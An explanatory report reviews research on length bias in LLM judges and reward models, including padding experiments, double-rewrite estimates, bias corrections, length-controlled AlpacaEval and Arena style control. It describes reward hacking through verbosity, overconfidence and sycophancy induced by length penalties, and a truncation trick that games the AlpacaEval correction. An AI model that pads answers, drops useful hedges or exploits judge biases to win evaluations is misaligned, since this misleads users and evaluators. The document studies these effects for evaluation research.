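The researchers changed desirability by asking for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping information mass about the same. Each kind won well below 50% of the time. They changed information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16% of the time and the detailed ones 66%. When 25 people who worked on language models or in related jobs judged the same kinds of answers, the concise ones won 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62%.

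Comparing concise with detailed answers doesn't separate information from length, because the detailed answers had more of both. A better test pasted the same answer three times, which added length but no information. With GPT-4 as the judge, these copies won less than half the time, but they should have won more often if length alone decided the votes. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B as the judge, the copies had a much higher win rate, so length can sway a weak judge even without new information. A triple copy is easier to spot than the padding in P, so GPT-4 might have been less strict with P.

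Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers within set ranges of length:

| Average words | Average entropy per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy rose by only a quarter while the word count grew sixfold, and it rose more slowly as the answers got longer. The win rate also rose up to about 700 words, then fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, such as poorer consistency. The judge may also have treated the last 200 words as unnecessary, but the experiment doesn't test this.

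### Does information mass distinguish needed from surplus information?

It does not, because nothing in the measure represents what the reader already knows. The definition of hazard in B adds the same entropy whether a nurse or a biostatistician reads it. The framework can account for some kinds of useless text, but it has no place for over-explaining:

| Added text | Information mass | Desirability | Needed? |
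|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer pasted again | Unchanged | Lower | No |
| Unrelated details | May rise | Lower | No |
| Definition of hazard, for the nurse | Higher | Unchanged | Often |
| Definition of hazard, for the biostatistician | Higher | Unchanged | No |

Desirability, by definition, can't depend on length, so it can't cover the biostatistician's case. If the biostatistician were the annotator and rejected answers that explain too much, desirability would depend on how much an answer explains, and so in practice on its length.

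In an example from Hu and colleagues, the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer with several hundred words of reasoning, while the human raters chose a much shorter one. The researchers say that such a simple question did not warrant the longer answer, which is a judgement about need that can't be made from entropy.

A measure that takes the question into account gets closer. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, score how far an answer reduces uncertainty about what the user asked. If A is the evidence given so far and e is a new piece, the gain from e is

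Δ(e | A) = P(A and e) − P(A)

where P is the total progress on the question. An irrelevant piece gains nothing, and a relevant piece gains less if the answer has already covered its content. This would mark down most of the padding in P. But He and colleagues note that the score isn't the user's own change in belief, because users may have private knowledge that the conversation doesn't reveal. The biostatistician's answer would still earn credit for defining hazard. The gain is also never negative, so the measure can't represent explanations that get in an expert's way.

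One remedy would be to add the reader's knowledge, K, to what the measure takes as given. If W is what the reader has to find out in order to act, the value of answer a would be

H(W | q, K) − H(W | q, K, a)

Here H is ordinary entropy, or uncertainty, and q is the question. For a biostatistician, K already includes the definition of hazard, so repeating it doesn't reduce uncertainty and scores zero. For a nurse, the same definition could score high. K is hard to determine because preference records don't contain it.

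Without labels of need, even the comparison of B with P can mislead. In a hypothetical world 3, raters choose B over either S or P 65% of the time because they like extra information, whether or not they need it. B beats P by the same margin as in world 1, and only labels of need can distinguish the two worlds. A direct effect at equal length is therefore evidence that raters responded to content, but not that they needed it.

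Judges of this kind exist, at least among models that judge answers about images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) define informativeness as how much fact, explanation and illustration an answer adds to a bare reply. They compared how often a judge agreed with people when people preferred the more informative answer and when they preferred the less informative one. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's agreement was 59 percentage points higher when people preferred the more informative answer, and the gap was still 45 points when the two answers were about equally long. In one example, the judge chose an answer that named a park, although the name wasn't visible in the picture and the same model identified this when asked directly.

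### Is length a fair proxy for thoroughness?

A developer could argue, with some justification, that a preference for length is a reasonable shortcut because thorough answers are usually longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias, yet acknowledges that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note that answers that are both complete and succinct are rare.

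Attempts to remove a preference for verbosity can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several newer reward models, trained on data curated for this purpose, penalised verbosity instead. These models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one.

Length is a fair proxy for how helpful an answer is when differences in length come mostly from content rather than padding, the content is correct and relevant, and readers don't already know it. The last condition matters because a thorough answer can still over-explain.

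The condition about correctness can fail even when longer answers win. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. This doesn't prove that length caused the choices, but a developer who judged clinical safety by length or votes would have been misled.

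Optimising for length breaks the condition about padding, as a simple model shows. Suppose an answer's length is c + p, where c is the number of words of useful content and p the number of words of padding, and that the two vary independently. The correlation between length and useful content is then

SD(c) / √(SD(c)² + SD(p)²)

where SD is the standard deviation. If useful content has a standard deviation of 100 words and padding one of 30, the correlation is 0.96 and length is an excellent proxy. Now suppose developers start training models to please judges who favour length. Padding is easier to produce than content, and some developers will add far more of it than others. If its standard deviation rises to 200 words, the correlation drops to 0.45. With roughly normal distributions, padding would make up about 80 of every 100 extra words, compared with 8 before.

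If every developer added the same amount of padding, the correlation would not change. Length would still rank the answers correctly, so checking the rankings would not reveal that every reader had more text to get through.

Dubois and colleagues also warn that some features predict human preferences at first but become less predictive once developers optimise for them. Length is easy to increase. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. Some of the added detail may have been useful, but the instruction gave the model no new information about the questions.

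A reward model trained on data where the proxy is reliable is likely to fail on data where it isn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with two other qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following. They trained reward models on pairs in which a fixed mix of the two determined the winner, and varied the correlation between them in the training data. When the correlation was 0.9, the models picked the winner in 67.6% of new pairs of the same kind, but in only 57.8% of pairs where the correlation was negative. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%.

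They think changes to the reward model's design can only partly make up for this, so they recommend changing how developers collect preferences. Developers would vary one feature of an answer at a time instead of recording votes on whatever answers the models write. For length, that would mean including pairs such as B and P, where both answers have the same word count but only one explains anything new.

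## What reward models learn about length, and what corrections remove

A reward model learns from recorded choices, so it can pick up any preference for length in them, whatever its cause, and it can also exaggerate that preference. Singhal and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 on models with 7 billion parameters. Those models are small and dated now, but the experiments still show how the exaggeration happens.

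### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained models on three datasets, and the answers grew longer in all of them. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. If training had only lengthened the answers, the average reward within each bin would have stayed the same, and the overall average would have risen only because more answers fell into the bins for longer answers.

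| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD (pairs written by a model) | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack (upvotes) | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

Stack's share is probably higher partly because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow. On WebGPT, few bins held answers from both before and after training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%.

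The other 98% isn't necessarily padding, because this method attributes the whole gain to length even when an answer moves up three bins by adding a useful explanation. Singhal and colleagues' sample answers contain both useful explanation and padding. One question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong, which might help a pupil, although some of the physics was muddled. Another question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The original answer was one sentence about muscle memory. The longer one added that some people may choose to stay in one position, mentioned medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

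The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

R*(y) = 1 − | len(y) / L − 1 |

Here len(y) is the answer's length and L is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and one of 78 tokens scores 0.5, whatever they contain. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model:

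| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the length formula | Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |

The formula did about as well as the reward model, but the last column suggests that the annotators weren't just counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for answers from the model trained on the formula, yet the longer answers won less often. The same was true on RLCD. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model was responsible, because without it the answers got longer but the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. Repetitive filler would have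 taken the model far from its starting point, so with the penalty, the easiest way to add words may have been to write more descriptive answers.

The recorded choices favored longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the choices in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the two answers' scores hardly differed, which suggests that the models learned little from those pairs. When the models were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the recorded choice.

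How a reward model's scores relate to length depends on what it was trained to judge. For one trained on judgements of harmlessness, the scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A correlation compares answers that differ in more than length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, ask instead how the reward would change if the same answer were longer. Their method has four steps:

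1. Take an answer and label it as short or long.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to the opposite length and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite that version back to the original length.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the shorter one's score from the longer one's.

For an answer y that starts out short, the estimated effect of length is

R(x, longer(y)) − R(x, shorter(longer(y)))

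For one that starts out long, it is

R(x, longer(shorter(y))) − R(x, shorter(y))

The estimate for the reward model is the difference in score between two rewrites, averaged over many answers. The subtraction leaves out the original answer because rewriting changes other things too. Reber and colleagues give the example of a film review that was full of typos and happened to start with a vowel. The reward model scored it −7.6. They asked for a version that did not start with a vowel, and the rewriter also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When the rewriter then restored the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score was still −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed the two-point increase to removing the vowel.

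The method assumes that accidental changes, such as corrected typos, are equally likely whether the rewriter is lengthening or shortening the text, and that their effect on the score is simply added to the effect of length. In tests where the true effect was close to zero, the double rewrite gave an estimate close to zero even when the researchers had planted misleading correlations in the data, while a simple comparison of averages did not.

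Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading reward models, using film reviews and answers from a forum for simple explanations. The simple comparison gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite, so they conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model was designed to fix several biases in another, including length bias, but the double rewrite suggested that it had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

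The paper also prints eight randomly chosen forum answers with their scores. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average. Between the two rewrites, the difference is 0.002, and the longer version scores lower in three of the eight. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they show where the gap comes from. Several originals are untidy posts, and rewriting them at any length cleans them up.

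These results are consistent with the growth in length that Singhal and colleagues saw. If explanations raise the score, a model trained on that score will write more of them, and its answers will grow longer as a by-product.

### Is "longer, with nothing else changed" a coherent edit?

Padding can lengthen an answer without changing anything else, but adding background can't. Suppose we ask a rewriter to lengthen S, the short answer about the hazard ratio, and change nothing else. It could return P, the padded version, or B, the version with background. P follows the instruction more closely, since the definition in B is new content, but a model that tries to be helpful might well write B. If it writes P, the method estimates how padding affects the score. If it writes B, the estimate includes the value of the definition, so it is closer to the total effect of adding background.

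In one printed example of this problem, a forum post listed the advantages of SSDs, including "smaller form factors available". The longer rewrite spelled out the abbreviation as "Solid State Drives". The second rewrite, which was meant to be shorter again, compared SSDs with hard disk drives and called their smaller sizes ideal for compact devices. The original scored 0.134, the longer rewrite 0.174 and the second rewrite 0.163, so the method attributes the difference between the two rewrites, about 0.01, to length. But the spelled-out name is background that a beginner might need. Both rewrites also included some explanation that the original post lacked, so any effect of that explanation on the score cancelled out of the estimate.

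A small estimate therefore doesn't show that background has no effect on a reward model's scores. The calculation leaves out explanation that survives the second rewrite and counts explanation that the second rewrite removes as length. Reber and colleagues accept that such edits are always somewhat ambiguous, and recommend reading the rewrites and making the instruction more precise. For background, that would mean getting separate estimates from two instructions, one asking for restatement without new information and the other asking for definitions of terms a nurse might not know.

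### Where reward models and people disagree

Reward models could favour longer answers simply because people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) checked this by giving reward models and people the same pairs of answers. They used the double-rewrite method to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. For these two features, the questions were 100 short queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three crowd workers judged each pair.

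| Feature added to the answer | Reward models chose that version | People chose that version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models preferred longer answers about 26 percentage points more often than people did, and answers with more jargon about 27 points more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges that have since been superseded (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and on vagueness, which here means touching on many points without detail.

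The human figures are uncertain. After the researchers set aside ties and split votes, 89 pairs remained for length, so the 33.7% has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44%. The raters also disagreed often. The reported agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 72%, so only about one pair in six was unanimous. The raters may have needed different amounts of explanation or had no strong view.

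People chose the shorter version here, which is surprising because the experts and lawyers in earlier studies tended to prefer longer answers. The difference may come from the original answers. GPT-4o had first answered each question as helpfully as it could, so any added text was more likely to be unnecessary, whereas the shorter answers in Wu and Aji's study had only about 50 words.

Some of the added text was informative, though. In the researchers' example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise grew to include jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, a detail readers could act on. It also gained phrases such as "muscular fortification", which made it harder to read.

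The result for jargon depends even more on the reader. The researchers prompted for terminology to suit "a technically proficient audience" in one version and for language that a non-expert could understand in the plainer one. The raters were crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom who were not selected for knowledge of the topics. Their 20.9% is good evidence that reward models overrate jargon for general readers, but a biostatistician might have chosen the technical version more often.

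The preferences in the training data leaned only slightly in the same direction, as in Singhal and colleagues' data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from these reward models' training data, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time.

### Correcting the training data

A good correction would remove P's advantage over S but keep B's advantage for a nurse who needs the definition. A test would need both kinds of pair to show whether a correction does this, and hardly any published test has both.

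The simplest correction is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at every size of length gap. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but a model trained on the balanced data wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the standard version. Because accuracy here means agreement with the recorded choices, a drop could mean either that the reward model stopped rewarding useful background or that it stopped rewarding padding that had impressed raters.

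Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs instead. They had GPT-4o lengthen answers that had lost a comparison and kept them as the losers, to teach the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it is longer. After further training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models chose the longer version 15.2 percentage points less often (95% interval 0.7 to 29.7). Their disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 points, and the interval ran from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The results for jargon were clearer. The preference for it fell by 25.8 points and the disagreement with people by 17.0.

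Because this test includes human choices on the same pairs, it could detect a correction that went against what readers wanted. It found no clear improvement or harm from correcting for length. But it doesn't show whether the correction removes padding or background, because nobody labelled the added text as one or the other.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate content from length more explicitly. They had GPT-4o mini edit answers in two ways. Some edits changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler and redundant sentences. Others changed the content but kept roughly the same length, for example by removing or substituting details. A classifier then checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

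The first kind diagnoses length bias. Suppose a reward model scores B above S. The method shortens B to about the length of S, keeping the meaning, and scores it again. If the shortened B scores below S, the preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues flag a pair as length-biased when more than half of its edited versions produce a flip. They flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. They had sampled only pairs in which the longer answer had won and the lengths differed noticeably, so this isn't the rate for preference data in general.

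The diagnosis depends on the edit preserving the meaning, but B can't keep all its background at that length. If the shortened B loses its definition and the classifier doesn't notice, the reward model may be right to score it below S. The method would still count the lower score as evidence that B had won because of its length, and add the flipped pair to the training data with S as the winner.

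The second kind of edit works against this by teaching the reward model to score an answer above an equally long version with details missing or replaced, much as B should score above P. But it protects all informative content, including definitions that a biostatistician doesn't need.

Kim and colleagues measured success on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Their starting reward model strongly favored longer answers, choosing the shorter one in only 24.9% of pairs. The fully retrained version chose it in 49.3%, which is close to chance. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so removing credit for needed background could only raise the score. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

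The results are more encouraging when the corrected reward model is used to train an answering model. The trained model's answers were 45% shorter on average than those of a model trained with the uncorrected reward model, yet an LLM judge preferred them to a fixed opponent's answers more often (32.6% against 28.5%). Much of the missing text therefore can't have mattered to the judge's preferences. The comparison doesn't show whether any of it would have mattered to a beginner, because the judge wasn't evaluating the answers for a particular reader.

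### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Some questions call for longer answers than others, so removing the effect of length everywhere is bound to cause some mistakes. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) propose an adaptive correction that gives length more weight for some prompts than for others. The reward model has three parts, which combine as

R(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

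where q is a quality score, l is a length score and p is a weight that depends only on the prompt. Training pushes the correlation between q and the number of tokens toward zero and makes the correlation for l as high as possible. Suppose two answers have the same quality score, 1, and length scores of 0.5 and 1.5. If p is 0.8, their totals are 1.4 and 2.2, so the longer answer has a clear advantage. If p is 0.1, they are 1.05 and 1.15, and length hardly matters.

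Bu and colleagues tested this on WebGPT against the balancing method and ODIN, an earlier method that also separates quality from length but discards the length score.

| Reward model | Error rate where people chose the longer answer | Error rate where people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
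| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Where people had chosen the longer answer, the adaptive method raised the error rate by 11 percentage points, while balancing and ODIN each raised it by about 25. The adaptive method also had the highest overall accuracy, but it was slightly less accurate than the uncorrected model on Stack and when the researchers started from either of two other base models. It still beat balancing and ODIN in each of those cases.

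The same ordering appeared after they trained answering models. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on the uncorrected reward model. On prompts where people had chosen the longer answer, the adaptive version won 40% of comparisons and lost 30%, while ODIN won 26% and lost 40%. The balanced version lost 56%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 228 for the adaptive version and 261 for the uncorrected model, so it had probably cut something that GPT-4o favored.

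Bu and colleagues put a pair in the first group if the longer answer won. They call this group "length-sensitive", although its questions may not need a long answer. If a careless rater had chosen P over S, that pair would be in the group, and a reward model that stopped favouring P would be marked wrong on it. The test measures how much of the human preference for length survives the correction, but not how much of that preference came from need.

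The method also can't learn who is asking unless the prompt mentions it, so a nurse and a biostatistician who type the same question get the same weight p. The length score is roughly as high for P as for B. The method can still learn that some types of question usually get longer answers, which is useful.

### When a correction penalises explanation

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models would still score a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was much longer. They used school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem, a model wrote a correct answer and a wrong one, averaging about 171 and 184 words respectively. It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words by adding explanation, detail on each step and context. The researchers recorded how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one,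 then applied their own correction.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of about equal length, and it seemed accurate only when the correct answer was longer. The four newer models erred in the opposite direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the wrong answer above a short correct answer 19% of the time and above a fully explained one 44% of the time.

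The reversals are mistakes for any reader, because no reader is better off with a wrong answer, even if many wouldn't need 477 words on a school problem and some of the text may have been filler. The instructions also asked for the extra text to be mostly explanation, so this is better evidence than most that a correction can remove credit an answer earned for background.

Fein and colleagues' own correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers it computes before giving a score. They average the activations for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, d, that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the activations h of any new answer:

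h_new = h − (d · h) d

This correction needs no retraining. It narrowed the gap between short and long correct answers in all five models, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Their test can detect a correction that penalises explanation so heavily that incorrect answers score higher than correct ones, but not whether a reward model still gives credit for explanation that a reader needs. The direction d comes from answers with added explanation, so removing it may remove the credit for a useful definition along with the penalty. A fourth kind of answer, correct and equally long but filled with restatement, would have helped to separate the two. Fein and colleagues note that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure in open-ended writing,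 which is where background matters most.

### When a length penalty leads to overconfidence

Even a correction that shortens answers as intended can make them worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for length:

R_new(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · tokens / 100

They compared λ = 0, which is no penalty, with 4 and 8, and ran each setting four times. The results at the two ends were:

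| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have considered the training a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, which suggests that the penalty changed both.

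Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a shift in what training exploits. Reward models tend to favour confident wording, and a length penalty further encourages dropping hedges because they add words. Some hedges are stock caveats that nobody needs, but Steyvers and colleagues found that others help readers judge which answers to trust. Removing the useful ones would save a few tokens but make that judgement harder. The loss of hedges doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy. The model may also have left out reasoning that helped it reach the right answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

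The reward model in this experiment was Skywork-Llama-8B, which Fein and colleagues had found to penalise long correct answers in mathematics. Across a broader set of answers, its scores rose somewhat with length, so a length penalty wasn't obviously misguided. But an average across topics can hide an overcorrection in one of them.

A penalty on length could also favour responses that flatter the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the researchers saw no significant change in sycophancy.

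They classify corrections by what happens to the true quality of the answers and to flaws other than the one the developer targeted:

| True quality | Other flaws stay the same | Other flaws change |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If a length correction removed background that readers need, that would usually be an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. One is that the correction is too strong, which a weaker version will fix. The other is that it targets a partly informative feature. Weakening the correction generally won't help then, because it still removes the informative part along with the rest. Length is such a feature, since some of the words are definitions that readers need.

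They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training produces new answers, which depend on the starting model. For example, a reward model might favour confident wording but no longer favour length. Training would push a starting model that hedges in only some answers toward answers without hedges. If the starting model always hedged to the same degree, there would be no variation in confidence for training to reinforce. The fixed test gives the same result in both cases because it scores the same reward model on the same answers.

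A correction by other researchers shows how such a test can mislead. It estimates the overall relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average correlation across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models now scored shorter ones higher, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original one. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters, because training compares answers to the same prompt.

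Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to establish that the correction succeeded. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, in the original results or when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the method. These five include the methods that Singhal, Bu and Fein each developed with colleagues. Another twelve reported that the trained model's answers improved, but did not track other flaws closely enough to rule out that one flaw had replaced another.

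They propose training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to pick the best of many answers, and then examining the results. They recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, with at least two different starting models. None of these measures would detect a missing definition. An answer could be short, correct, suitably cautious and free of flattery, and still leave the nurse believing that 20% fewer patients had the event. To catch that, a developer would have to mark the definition in advance as something the nurse needs, then count how often answers keep it after the correction while losing the restatement and stock caveats.

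## What length-controlled evaluation subtracts

Benchmarks that compare finished models can also favour longer answers, so a verbose model may rank above a better one. This happened with AlpacaEval, whose LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues explain that its designers first left length uncorrected because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues therefore introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

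The published scores are out of date, since the leaderboard is from March 2024, when a preview of GPT-4 Turbo ranked first and Claude 3 Opus second. The method still matters because leaderboards in use in 2026 apply the same idea.

### How the regression works

The method fits a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

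P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

where logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, Δ is the length of m's answer minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is how strongly length affects m's results. The tanh function levels off, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so each further increase in length counts for less. The third term accounts for prompt difficulty, since the baseline might, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. Here γ_x measures how hard each instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow models to differ in how much that difficulty affects them.

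After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, φ_m is 0.6, and its answer to an instruction of average difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, so the sum is 0.06 and the predicted win rate is 51%. The correction sets the length term to zero, which lowers the predicted win rate to logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

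The result still behaves like a win rate. A baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the second scores 40% against the first. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all models together, and the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores.

A developer could exploit a correction like this by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers would nearly all lose, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and the model would look strong at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ_m small, so that the regression attributes poor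 results to the model terms first. The penalty reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate.

### Verbosity and agreement with people

To test whether developers could still gain by asking for longer answers, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible:

| Model | Concise: raw, length-controlled | Ordinary: raw, length-controlled | Detailed: raw, length-controlled |
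|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (the baseline) | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |

The length correction removed nearly all of the gain GPT-4 Turbo got from being asked for detail, but only about 40% of Claude 2.1's. The rest of Claude's gain could be leftover length bias or credit for better content.

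Controlling for length also changed the leaderboard. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of the Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters fell eight places, from 34.9% to 30.0%. The biggest falls were among open models trained on human preferences, which would make sense if their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

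Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings with those from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They also tested two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer and one for prompts where it was shorter.

| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across the three verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncating answers |
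|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaged over longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The improvement in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it is promising but not conclusive. The comparison also depends on the quality of Arena's votes, which Dubois and colleagues call a "silver standard" because internet users may focus on surface features. Arena's operators later found that the votes do appear to reward length. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's judgments still brought its ranking closer to Arena's, probably because GPT-4 had given length more weight than people did. The correlation compares the order of whole models, so it can be high even if the method misjudges a particular definition.

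### Adding length to Arena's ranking

Chatbot Arena's operators adopted a similar correction for human votes, which they call style control. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score whole models instead of single answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they add terms for length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The length term uses

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

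which they then normalise. This makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33.

Adding a short definition can therefore count as a large difference. The hazard-ratio answer S has 25 words, and B adds a definition and an assumption to reach 90, which gives a difference of 0.57. Lengthening a 400-word answer to 1,440 words gives the same value.

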